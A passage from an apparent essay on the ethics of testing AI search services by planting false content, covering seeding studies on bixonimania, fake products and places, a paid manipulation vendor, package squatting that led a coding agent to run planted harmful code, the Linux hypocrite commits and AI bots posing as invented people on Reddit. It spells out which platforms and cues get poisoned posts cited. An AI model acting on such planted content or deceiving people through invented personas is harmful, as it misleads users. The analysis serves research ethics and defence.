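Researchers can estimate how many strangers will land on a page from the rate of stray visits and the time it spends online:

expected visits = visits per day × days online

At two stray visits a day, the expected number of visits is 28 for a page left up for 14 days and about 0.17 for a page left up for two hours. If visits arrive independently, the chance of at least one during those two hours is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 15%. Over 20 two-hour runs, the expected number rises to 3.3.

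The figure of two visits a day is an assumption. The researchers can replace it with a measurement by putting a blank page on the domain for a week and counting the visits in the log. The count will be rough, because many of the visitors will be bots and a page about dinner attracts more people than a blank one. The log also records visitors' network addresses, which the researchers should delete once they have their count.

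The estimate leaves out anyone who sees the false claim somewhere other than the page, such as in a web archive or in an AI answer that draws on a stored copy, because the researchers' log doesn't record them.

Suppose that one stranger every two days gets an answer based on the page, and that stored copies last for a week after the researchers take it down. The 14-day page then reaches 10.5 people through AI answers over 21 days and 28 through visits, for a total of 38.5. The two-hour page reaches about 3.5 people through answers and 0.17 through visits, for a total of about 3.7. Cutting the time online by a factor of 168 therefore cuts exposure by a factor of only about 10.

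Nobody outside the companies knows how long the copies last, so researchers should not rely on a short window if their payload could do real damage.

The estimate also does not measure harm. One programmer running fake code with a real key is a more serious outcome than 28 people reading a soup review.

### Checking that an invented name is free

An invented name protects real people only if nobody is using it. Researchers testing AI agents have given a fictional company a domain name that belonged to a real firm. An invented name can also contain a real one. One of the news outlets that Nestaas and colleagues invented, the Birchington News Network, carried a story about an art festival in Birchington, which is a real village in Kent. A cheerful story about local artists was unlikely to hurt anyone there, but a fake story about food poisoning at the festival might have.

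Luo and colleagues searched for V50TAIS and HSFAISZ, the name they used for their species sites, on several mainstream search engines before they built anything. They found no real person or organisation with either name. That may be enough for a string of letters that nobody would choose for a business. A believable name like Quillfeather's needs a longer check:

1. **Search for the name and its near neighbours.** The researchers look for the exact name on several search engines, and then for Quillfeathers, Quill Feather and Quill & Feather.
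2. **Ask the AI services.** Before the page exists, they ask each service they plan to test what Quillfeather's is. If one of them answers with a real restaurant that has a similar name, that restaurant's owner is the person most likely to suffer from the test.
3. **Look up the domains.** They check the name under .com, .co.uk and other common endings. Every address on the page should either belong to them or end in a reserved name.
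4. **Check official registers.** In Britain, these include the company register, the trade mark register and the public list of food hygiene ratings, which covers cafés that have no website.
5. **Check the details.** An invented chef may share a name with a real cook in Leeds, and an invented street may exist. For the phone number, they can use one of those that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets aside for television and radio drama.
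6. **Repeat the check.** They run it again on the day the page goes up and at intervals afterwards, keep dated records, and take the page down if a real business with the name appears.

A name may still be in use after a clean result, since a small business may appear in none of these places. A collision would then be bad luck rather than carelessness, and the researchers could show the records to an owner who complains.

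### What isolation costs

Most of these safeguards make the test less like the real web. How much that matters depends on how the AI service gets to the page.

| How the service reaches the page | How far researchers can hide it | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens it in a browser agent | Almost completely: online only during runs, at a random address | Whether users would ever arrive at such a page |
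| The question includes the page's address | Mostly: random address and noindex, but the service may keep a copy | Whether the service would have found the page |
| The question names the test domain or an invented word | Partly: the page has to stay in the index, with a low ranking | Whether the page would come up for ordinary questions |
| Someone asks an ordinary question | Hardly at all | Little about exposure, if the page does appear |

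Nestaas and colleagues named the test domain in their queries for most of their search experiments. They acknowledged that real users would be unlikely to phrase a question that way and that this might bias the results, but thought it a reasonable tradeoff for keeping fake cameras out of other people's searches. Naming the domain also let them change one page at a time and compare the answers. In the Cornell study's terms, they gave up measuring exposure to measure uptake cleanly.

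Isolating the test site made sense for a first demonstration, when the open question was whether a hidden instruction could sway a commercial product at all, but it would be a poor choice for a study of how often the public sees manipulated answers. Liu and colleagues found that AI services can ignore a self-hosted site altogether, so removing the isolation may not help such a study.

Invented subjects have their own drawback. An AI service that finds a review of Quillfeather's has nothing else to compare it with, whereas a famous restaurant has years of reviews. Before the researchers added hidden instructions in the camera experiment, Bing recommended the real brands much more often than the invented one, probably because it recognised their names. Luo and colleagues likewise limited their phishing finding to new subjects that the search service had not yet indexed. A test with an invented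 restaurant can therefore show how easily someone could promote an unknown place, but it gives little idea of how easily they could ruin a well-known one.

Researchers who need an established target can use their own web pages. Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked AI services about the lab without mentioning GitHub. Both that page and the lab's main website already ranked among the top five results for the lab's domain name, so the test needed no artificial query. GPT-4o, accessed through Perplexity, repeated the claim in all eight trials in which it read the page. Bing gave a version of the claim in all five of its trials.

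The researchers bore most of the harm, because the AI answers described their own website as untrustworthy. Anyone else who asked about the lab while the footnote was up could have got the same false warning, but a prospective student who believed it would have ended up on another of the lab's pages. A restaurant owner could similarly volunteer to let researchers publish a false claim about her soup. She could accept the risk to her business, but she could not consent on behalf of customers who believed the claim.

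## Placing false content on sites that others run

If the researcher posts her review of Quillfeather's on a Leeds forum instead of her own site, she can no longer control who copies it or how long it stays online. The review could then cause contamination, which is when test material spreads or persists beyond the experiment in search indexes, archives, training data or other people's writing. A page on a test domain can also cause contamination, but a popular forum has more readers, and they are more likely to repeat what they find there.

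### How a false review spreads

1. **Indexing.** A search engine's crawler fetches the forum thread and saves the text, so the engine can show the review from its own copy.
2. **AI answers.** Someone asks an AI service for unusual soup in Leeds. The service retrieves the review and recommends Quillfeather's, and she never opens the thread.
3. **Copying.** A food blogger who saw a similar answer adds Quillfeather's to a list of hidden gems without saying where he heard of it. AI services can now find two sources that look independent.
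4. **Archiving.** A web archive saves both pages.
5. **Training.** A company collects the blogger's list along with billions of other pages and trains a model on them. The model may then mention Quillfeather's without searching the web at all.

Deleting the forum post stops anyone from copying it again, but the search engine, the blogger, the archive and the AI company still have their copies. The researcher would have to ask each of them separately, and she may not know that the blogger exists. Even if the AI company agrees to help, it can't simply delete the information about one restaurant from a trained model.

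The third step does the most damage because it hides where the claim came from. *Scientific slop* (Greenbaum, 2026), an article about AI and genetics research, describes how this happens in science. A journal article cites a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), and the journal's readers assume the claim is well supported without realising that nobody reviewed the original. Withdrawing the original has a limited effect. Greenbaum cites a finding that only 5.4% of citations made after a retraction acknowledge it.

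### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team used at least three of these routes to spread claims about an invented eye disease. She wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, starting in early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids that screens supposedly cause. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described it as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini gave blue light as the cause.

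In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data. But the early answers probably came from live web searches, since chatbots were repeating the name within a few months of the first posts, and one of the preprints went up only in May. To show that a seeded claim had reached a model's training data, she would have had to ask a later model with its web search turned off.

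The bixonimania preprints contain deliberate jokes for anyone who reads them. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the methods section states that the paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. But the abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) gives almost no sign of this. It calls the disease "a recently identified dermatological condition" and describes a randomised trial with fifty participants. Search engines and hurried readers tend to see just the abstract, so a disclaimer protects people only if it appears in every part of a document that someone might read or copy on its own.

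*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and gives a reference. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, though she offers no measurements. The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The *Retraction* notice (2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and records that Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagree with the decision.

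The dermatologists are mainly to blame, since they can hardly have read what they cited. But their patients did nothing wrong, and they sat through examinations for a study that no longer counts. A hoax designed to catch careless readers will harm some of those readers and some of the people who depend on them, so a researcher planning one should count both groups when estimating the damage.

Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm, but following up would probably have helped more. The word "bixonimania" existed nowhere else, so a monthly search for it could have turned up the *Cureus* paper soon after publication, and an early letter to the journal might have led to a correction instead of a retraction. The server that hosted *Bixonimania*, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), withdrew it only on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting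 it. The preprint carried a Creative Commons licence allowing anyone to copy and redistribute it.

### What Liu and colleagues posted

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a much larger seeding study in the spring of 2026, for publication at the 2027 NDSS security symposium. They first put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English AI search services and collected 17,211 citations. Of the 20 sites each service cited most, between 8 and 19 let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tested how hard it was to register and post on 22 publishing platforms, trying to open three accounts on each and make up to 20 test posts from each account. On 15 of the 22, both steps were easy or moderately difficult.

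For the main experiment, the researchers published an article on each of three topics on nine platforms, 27 articles in all. ChatGPT wrote the drafts, and the researchers edited them. Each article included at least three "authority cues", such as statistics or attributed quotations.

- **An invented concept.** The "Cactus Gravity Protocol" supposedly cut damaging bubbles in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, according to a white paper from an institute that does not exist.
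- **An invented product.** An ergonomic keyboard supposedly reduced pressure on the wrists by 62.3%.
- **An opinion on a real question.** An article on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years claimed that AI tools already complete 91.3% of junior developers' tasks. The report it credited was invented.

Eight of the ten services cited the posts about the invented Cactus Gravity Protocol within a week. From the day a service first cited them, 62.9% of answers on the topic cited the posts and 32.2% repeated an invented detail. The figures were 36.4% and 4.7% for the keyboard, and 18.8% and 3.5% for the opinion piece. Services can cite plenty of other writing about AI and programming jobs, which probably explains part of the difference, though the topics also differed in other ways.

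The researchers later wrote three posts about each of ten more things they had made up, and at least one service cited the posts for nine of them. The nine included a skewer shop, which seven services cited, and a soymilk stall open from 22:30 to 03:00, which five cited.

The researchers also compared sites. For each of five real but little-visited travel destinations, they put one article on a platform that AI services often cite and a matching article with conflicting claims on a site the services rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform was the first to be cited or have a detail repeated. The researchers then kept adding articles to the rarely cited sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 articles to get a citation, and the least successful, the self-hosted site, still had none after 40. This is good evidence that the choice of site matters,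 but the size of the effect is less certain. The paper describes the favourable and unfavourable articles as counterbalanced, yet its appendix lists the favourable one on the often-cited platform in every pair, so tone may account for some of the difference.

### Was the material harmless?

Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and anything aimed at vulnerable people. They also said they had avoided safety and medical claims in the travel articles. The Cactus Gravity Protocol easily meets this standard because it concerns fuel tanks in orbit, which very few people operate.

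The travel articles do not meet it. According to the appendix, the unfavourable ones mentioned petroleum pollution above a health threshold, toxic gas, seawater unfit for swimming and poor restaurant hygiene. The favourable ones recommended camping close to a lake of magma and watching the sunset from an airport runway after the day's flights. The paper omits the place names and does not confirm the claims. If the toxic gas is real, the article recommending the campsite omitted a danger that could kill a visitor. If it isn't, the unfavourable article contained a false warning that may have cost local guides some business. The researchers also made the extra posts in the site comparison unfavourable, so the claims most likely to hurt a real place were the ones they posted most.

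The mistake was probably to screen topics rather than individual claims. Advice about where to swim or sleep is safety advice, even though travel planning sounds like a safe topic. The article about programmers has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a student choosing a degree might take its invented figure of 91.3% seriously.

The soymilk stall is a milder case, similar to Quillfeather's. Someone who believed an AI answer could have gone out at two in the morning to look for the stall. That would have been little worse than annoying, and the researchers could have prevented it by putting the stall in a fictional town.

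### What they removed and whom they told

The paper mentions labels only at the clean-up stage, when Liu and colleagues added disclaimers to posts they could still edit. They deleted all the posts under their own accounts within four weeks of the end of each phase, logged every deletion, watched for people resharing the material, and later asked all ten services about the topics again. The paper does not report what that last check found.

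It does report the first few days after deletion. The researchers deleted the 27 main articles after their Day 11 measurements and kept asking the services questions through Day 15. Citations of the opinion piece had stopped by Day 12. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, kept citing the deleted Cactus Gravity Protocol articles until the measurements ended. Citations of the keyboard pages moved from Qwen, another service, to Yuanbao and Doubao after the pages were deleted.

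It may be better to correct a false post before deleting it. Greenbaum argues that services that index scientific papers, such as PubMed and Google Scholar, should keep retracted ones "visible but disabled", with a permanent watermark and a warning that software can read. Researchers could similarly replace each false post with a short notice ("This was a test. The Cactus Gravity Protocol does not exist") and delete the notice a month or two later. A user who clicked on an outdated citation would then find the correction instead of an error message, and a returning crawler would collect it too. However, the host would have to keep the researchers' page for longer.

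Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten AI search companies, and six acknowledged them. The paper reports no similar disclosure to the platforms that carried the posts, apart from requests to remove the posts a vendor had made.

### Were the hosts wronged?

The hosts had little to gain from the study and did a good deal of unpaid work for it. Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, carried at least 71 of the posts: 3 from the main experiment, 10 from the later set of inventions, 5 from the vendor, and 53 from a test of whether posting more articles brings more citations. Those 53 described imaginary parts for a powered exoskeleton. Posting more articles did bring more citations, but with diminishing returns: one article got 24 and twenty got 128.

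Liu and colleagues can fairly reply that Sohu is a large company, that its systems review posts within minutes, and that it already carries plenty of marketing. They used only ordinary accounts and tried to follow the content rules. They probably did Sohu very little harm.

A host can have a complaint even if it loses little. If a stranger borrows a bicycle overnight and returns it clean, the owner has lost nothing and may still object. Sohu offers its pages for people to publish articles, and the researchers used them to plant fictions that readers and machines had to take as genuine. They also learned that outsiders can use the site to influence AI answers, which is useful for Sohu to know, and they could have told Sohu afterwards in one email. A small forum with volunteer moderators would have a much stronger complaint, because dealing with 53 fake articles could take up a moderator's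 weekend.

### Paying a manipulation vendor

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 for 13 posts. They told the vendor they were researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and chose the cheapest option. The supposed publication was about "PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography", an imaging technique they had made up. The vendor confirmed payment at 18:16 and had delivered the posts on five platforms by 18:44. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented details.

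The best argument for the purchase is that vendors' advertisements prove very little. The researchers had found 13 companies offering this kind of service, and nobody outside the companies could check their claims. The $14 the researchers paid was also too little to finance an industry. Trading-standards officers similarly buy counterfeit handbags to prove that a shop sells them. But the officers lock the handbags in an evidence room, while the researchers' purchase put 13 misleading pages where the public could see them.

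They also gave up control of those pages, because the posts were on the vendor's accounts. The researchers could only ask the vendor and the platforms to delete the posts, and record which ones stayed up. If each request had a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting all 13 removed would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The paper classes coordinated commercial posting among methods that may violate platforms' terms. The researchers avoided such methods in their own posts but then paid the vendor to use them.

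The researchers could have made a more defensible purchase by promoting a real paper. They told the vendor they had a recent publication to promote, and most researchers do have one. A new preprint with an unusual coined term in the title would have worked as a marker, and anyone who looked it up would have found a genuine paper. The vendor would still have been disguising an advertisement as ordinary posts, but nobody would have read a falsehood because of it. One such purchase seems acceptable as evidence that the trade exists. Repeating it with dozens of vendors to estimate a success rate would mean paying for a small advertising campaign.

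### A squatting study that published no falsehoods

Programmers often ask an AI coding assistant to download a project by name, and the assistant has to work out the full address. Sometimes it makes up an address that nobody has registered. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues asked what would happen if an attacker registered those addresses first, a practice known as squatting. The risk is serious because many assistants can run the code they download.

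A research team registered a plausible but wrong address on GitHub and several wrong names on ClawHub, a public marketplace for add-ons to AI assistants. An ethics board approved the plan beforehand. The researchers put a copy of the original software at each address, so that anyone who arrived by mistake would still get working software. They added the malicious instructions only after downloading the copy to their own test machine. They also hid the GitHub copy between experiments and deleted everything at the end.

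This design splits the attack into two parts, much as the Cornell simulation separated exposure from uptake, and only the first part took place in public. The coding assistant Cursor, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, fetched the researchers' copy in 7 of 20 trials. In 5 of those 7, it then ran the harmful code that the researchers had added locally, so the whole attack worked in 25% of the 20 trials.

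The main drawback is that researchers cannot tell from a harmless copy whether GitHub or ClawHub would have caught a malicious one. Spira and colleagues acknowledge this and point to another study that found 824 malicious add-ons on ClawHub. ClawHub raised the same point in its reply, saying its scans and reviews block harmful releases.

The copies also carried some risk. A copy does not receive the original's later security fixes, and a stranger who installed one might keep it for years. Deleting the registered names could also let attackers who have read the paper register them. ClawHub told the researchers that it was considering reserving high-risk names. If a host will reserve a name, the researchers should hand it over before they delete anything.

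### A journalist's hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He based the ranking on a nonexistent championship in South Dakota and put himself first. Germain (2026) explains in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that he invented some of the other names and that the rest belonged to real journalists who had given permission. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating his ranking.

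Almost nobody could have been misled by accident. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic. A week after the BBC article, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that still named Germain as the reigning champion, but called him "self-proclaimed" and explained that his page was a deliberate fake. News coverage of a hoax can therefore correct it, and for a subject this silly the coverage soon outnumbers the original, but a researcher whose paper gets no press can't count on that correction.

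Germain's result also weakens the argument that researchers need to post on other people's sites, such as forums, because he needed only one page on his own. He is a known journalist with an existing website, and he chose a subject with no competition. Either could explain why he succeeded when Liu and colleagues got no citations from 40 posts on a self-hosted site. A researcher whose new test domain fails could therefore try an established page of her own, such as a university profile, before she tries anyone else's.

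### Which falsehoods are safe to plant

Germain's false claim about eating hot dogs was only about himself and people who had agreed to it. It was harmless because nobody makes a decision based on how many hot dogs a reporter can eat. If he had instead called himself the best pension adviser in journalism, the claim would still have been about him, but a reader who believed it could have lost her savings. Researchers therefore need to ask both whom a claim is about and what someone who believed it would do.

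Medical falsehoods fail on the second question. A person who asks a chatbot about sore, itchy eyes may have an infection, and an answer about bixonimania could delay her treatment or lead her to buy blue-light glasses. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after more likely explanations. This lowers the risk, but people who reach the end of such a list are often still looking for a diagnosis.

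Financial falsehoods can cost people money before anyone corrects them, and the researchers will rarely be able to pay it back. Correcting a false claim about a candidate after the vote can't undo any effect it had on the result. Inventing a candidate or company doesn't solve the problem, because the claim can still influence what people think about real ones. For all three kinds, the realistic options are to test on a closed copy or have the provider run the test.

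### The arguments for and against seeding

Someone who defends planting false content on other people's sites can argue as follows:

1. Vendors already place misleading material on these sites, and AI services already repeat it.
2. AI companies and hosts will fix the problem sooner if researchers measure it.
3. An invented, low-stakes claim that the researchers later remove does almost no harm.
4. It is permissible to do something with a real benefit and almost no harm, even on someone else's site.

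There is decent evidence that such vendors exist, but not of how much they affect. Liu and colleagues confirmed one sale and do not generalise from it.

The record on fixes is mixed. Six AI companies told Liu and colleagues that they would take the findings into account. Google told Spira and colleagues that it had filed a bug, and ClawHub said it was weighing several changes, but GitHub and OpenAI judged the problem to be outside their bug-reporting programmes. A defender can argue, perhaps rightly, that research often works slowly, through later products and standards, but that is a reason to expect only a modest benefit.

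The third premise is true of the Cactus Gravity Protocol but not of bixonimania. Liu and colleagues had a careful policy and still published claims about toxic gas, which weakens the defender's reply that bixonimania only shows the need to choose claims carefully. Anyone who relies on the third premise should have an outsider read every sentence before it goes online.

The fourth premise compares total benefits with total harms but does not account for who receives them. The AI companies receive a free security report and the researchers a publication, while the host receives 53 articles about an exoskeleton that does not exist. This imbalance may be tolerable when the burden on the host is very small, but that does not justify leaving the host out of the disclosure.

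The case against seeding is shorter:

1. Planting a falsehood on someone else's site misleads people who had reason to trust the site.
2. The researchers cannot be sure of taking it back.
3. They could have learned the same thing by posting something true.
4. So they should not plant the falsehood.

The first premise is weaker if only the researchers ever search for the invented name, because the false content then misleads no one except any moderator who approves it. The second premise applies to anything published, including honest mistakes, and its importance depends on what is left behind. A few stray mentions of the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 2030 would be a nuisance, but false claims left in the scientific literature are a more serious worry. Greenbaum supports controlled stress tests of scientific databases but puts them last in his list of reforms, after systems that can trace where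 a claim has gone, which mostly do not exist yet.

The third premise is the strongest, and seeding studies have paid it too little attention. Liu and colleagues tested whether a new post on a popular site would reach AI answers, and they state that they were not measuring whether the answers were correct. They needed posts about something new, with traceable details, but the posts did not have to be false. One of their most successful inventions was a photography project with 2,874 participants in 37 cities, which eight of the ten services cited. They could instead have given a real project an odd name, invited a dozen friends to take photographs, and reported the true numbers.

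The researcher in Leeds can do this too, by eating at a real restaurant and writing an honest review for the forum that describes the soup in words nobody else would use. The forum gains a review, and if an AI answer repeats her phrase, she learns how quickly a forum post can reach AI answers. She should still mention that she is studying AI search, since she chose the wording for a reason other members would not guess.

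A researcher who posts a true statement can't learn from it whether the service would have rejected a false one. To test that, she can add the false sentence to a private copy of the page and give the copy to an AI agent on her own computer, as Spira and colleagues did with their malicious code. The two tests together will not exactly match a live attack, because moderators and spam filters may treat an honest review differently from a dishonest one.

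## Consent, deception and what ethics boards review

The researcher in Leeds can only find out whether the forum's moderators catch fake reviews by sending them one, which makes the moderators subjects of her experiment. Normally she would need their informed consent. People give informed consent when they know what a study involves and what it could do to them, understand it, and agree without pressure. They can also drop out later.

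An ethics board can waive the requirement for consent. US federal rules allow a waiver if the study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without one, and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Deception means telling participants something false or hiding what the study is about. Researchers who use it should normally debrief participants afterwards, explaining what they did and why. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, generally expects a debriefing even when the deception was mild.

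People can agree in general to being tricked, even though telling them the specific trick beforehand would stop it from working. For example, a company can tell its staff in January that it will send fake phishing emails some time that year, and a test in March will still work.

### Testing a system or testing people

Researchers who attack a service often say that they are testing a system, not people. One way to check is to ask whether the experiment would work if nobody but the researchers took part. A jailbreak test would, because the chatbot answers the prompt by itself, but a test of whether moderators catch a fake review would not, because they have to read it. An experiment that passes this check can still harm someone. For example, a test of whether ChatGPT cites a false page needs no human participants, but a stranger may act on the answer.

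The law is narrower. US rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (quoted in Duke University Health System, 2026), and nearly every attack study meets that definition. Most still go unreviewed because the rules cover only research on human subjects, and the researchers often obtain no data about the people they affect, such as the diner in Leeds who gets a false recommendation.

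| Study | Who could be affected | Data about those people | Human-subjects research under US rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak prompt from the researcher's own account | The provider's staff, if they investigate | None | No |
| A false page that AI services may cite | Anyone who gets the answer | None | Probably not |
| A fake review that tests moderators | The moderators | Whether they catch it | Arguably |
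| Bots that argue with forum members | The members | Whether they change their minds | Yes |

When a board rules that a study is not human-subjects research, it has found only that it has no authority over the study. That is not approval, so readers learn little about the study's safety from a paper that reports such a ruling.

### The hypocrite commits

Linux, the free software at the core of most servers and Android phones, depends on contributions from strangers. Anyone can email a proposed code change, called a patch, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a hidden flaw past the maintainers. They proposed the "hypocrite commit," a small patch that fixes a minor problem but also introduces a worse one.

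In August 2020 the researchers sent patches to kernel developers under false identities, according to a timeline that Cook (2021) helped publish for the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. IEEE S&P (2021), a statement from the conference that had accepted their paper, lists five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three had bugs, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not necessarily because of the bugs. One was valid and went into Linux. The researchers had sent the fifth, which was unrelated to the study, by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four, one of them valid, probably because it leaves out the accidental patch.

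The ethics board became involved only after the conference had accepted the paper. All four reviewers had recommended acceptance, which put the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member had briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. Then the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues objected in a letter to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on developers with no sign of ethics approval. They also warned that automated tools can copy a flawed patch into other versions of Linux without copying the later fix.

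The conference chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's board, which ruled that the study was not human-subjects research. The conference kept the paper. Months later, the full programme committee reviewed the documents and concluded that the board had received too little detail about the experiments. The committee also said it had made a mistake by allowing a ruling after the fact.

A different project led to the ban. On 6 April 2021, a Minnesota team sent five more patches, which the university describes as poor but submitted in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment. "I will now have to ban all future contributions from your University," he wrote, as quoted by a reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Kernel developers then had to recheck 435 earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation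 Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Even at ten minutes each, that would take more than 72 hours.

The Linux Foundation asked for a full list of the buggy patches and for the paper to be withdrawn, as Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports. On 26 April, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it, writing that they had studied the kernel community without "appropriate consent and approval". The conference chairs had been planning a vote on whether to retract it.

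#### Were they testing a process?

Lu had defended the study on Twitter as "a regular bug-patching process", and even in their apology, the researchers described their goal as finding problems with the patching process. But this process consists largely of people reading code, and the experiment would have had no result without them. Tarreau (2021), answering a critic of the kernel project on its mailing list, pointed to the individuals who review patches in their spare time in the evening.

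A reader of LWN thought the outrage overblown, since a bad patch is hardly comparable to slipping a drug into a maintainer's coffee. René Mayrhofer, one of the four people who had signed the letter to the conference, replied that wasted time is also a harm. Both have a point. A maintainer who reads one bad patch may lose half an hour, which calls for only a modest justification. But the harm grew once maintainers knew that the group had deceived them, because they could no longer take its earlier contributions on trust.

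The researchers' other defence, quoted in The Hacker News' *Minnesota University Apologizes for Contributing Malicious Code to the Linux Project* (2021), was that "we knew we could not ask the maintainers of Linux for permission". Reviewers who expect a trap will read more carefully, but employers routinely solve this problem. When an LWN reader compared the study to his workplace's fake phishing emails, another replied that a senior manager signs off on those and that staff have accepted the terms. Wu and Lu could have asked the Technical Advisory Board for permission without warning the individual reviewers.

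The programme committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have had "equivalent or better scientific value". That may overrate simulation, because paid volunteers reviewing invented software may be more or less careful than a tired maintainer. But the live test also provided little evidence. Three rejections in three attempts are statistically compatible with any true acceptance rate up to about 63%, since three rejections in a row would still happen one time in twenty at that rate. The committee found that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

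### The bots on r/changemyview

The University of Zurich team's experiment on Reddit was ethically worse than Wu and Lu's study, even though the Zurich team had an ethics review before it began and Wu and Lu did not.

People on r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. They award a "delta" to replies that succeed, which researchers can use to measure persuasion. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the Zurich team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

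The bots posed as invented people, including a male survivor of sexual assault, a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter, and someone opposed to rehabilitating criminals, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate AI used the posting histories of the people the bots were answering to guess their age, race, gender, location and politics. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out harmful or unethical content, which would mean they approved the comments written as an assault survivor.

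The moderators learned of the experiment from a message that the researchers described as "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, 2025), and told the forum's members in late April 2025. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit said it had not known about the experiment until it was over, and announced formal legal demands. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" in a statement quoted in Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*.

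The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The approval seems unsound. The reviewers should have refused the invented identities if they knew about them, and otherwise should have asked what the bots would say about themselves.

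#### The defence from importance

The researchers apologised to the moderators for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. But they argued that the topic's "high societal importance" made such a study crucial, even if it broke the rules.

Vice reports that, according to a draft of the study, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. The topic is important because the public would want to know if a government or a company could do the same across a whole platform. That does not justify every research method, however, and the moderators could name a less harmful one. They had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and they considered an OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

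An archive cannot show whether the person who posted an opinion would have changed it. The Zurich team could instead have asked the moderators to recruit members who agreed that some replies they got over the next few months might come from an AI. Those volunteers would probably have been warier than usual, so the finding would have been more convincing if the bots had still won many deltas.

If the bots were as persuasive as the defence implies, some members changed their views on race or sexual violence partly because of testimony from people who did not exist. The false testimony also makes the result harder to interpret, because a reply may have persuaded the reader through its argument, its invented life story or its guesses about the reader.

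The two Reddit studies also illustrate which research needs ethics review under US law, although that law does not bind a Swiss university. Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions* defines private behaviour as behaviour that a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. Posts on a public forum are not private by this definition, so a study that only analyses old posts often needs no review, whereas a study that replies to members does. The rule works less well for profiling, because an AI can combine the city a member mentioned in one post with the age she mentioned in another to build a profile she never published.

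### What conferences require instead

Many attack studies fall outside the boards' remit, so conference committees are often the first outsiders to review their ethics. The Minnesota case led the committees to take on this role. In its 2021 statement, IEEE S&P promised a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board had approved the study.

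| Conference | What researchers must write | When a paper can fail on ethics |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security '27 | An ethics appendix is "strongly encouraged" but no longer mandatory | At the discretion of the chairs and the programme committee |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | A mandatory statement on the submission form, and a section in the final paper | If it raises significant ethical or legal concerns, after a check by the research ethics committee |
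| NDSS 2027 | An optional section | If it fails to address ethical concerns adequately, whatever its scientific merit |

The fullest instructions are still those for USENIX Security '26, which made the appendix mandatory and allowed the chairs to reject a paper without review if it was missing or inadequate. By default, researchers had to carry out a stakeholder analysis:

1. List everyone the research could affect, including the research team, companies and society at large.
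2. Work out how the experiment and its publication could affect each of them. This covers tangible harms, such as lost money, and violations of rights, such as the right to informed consent.
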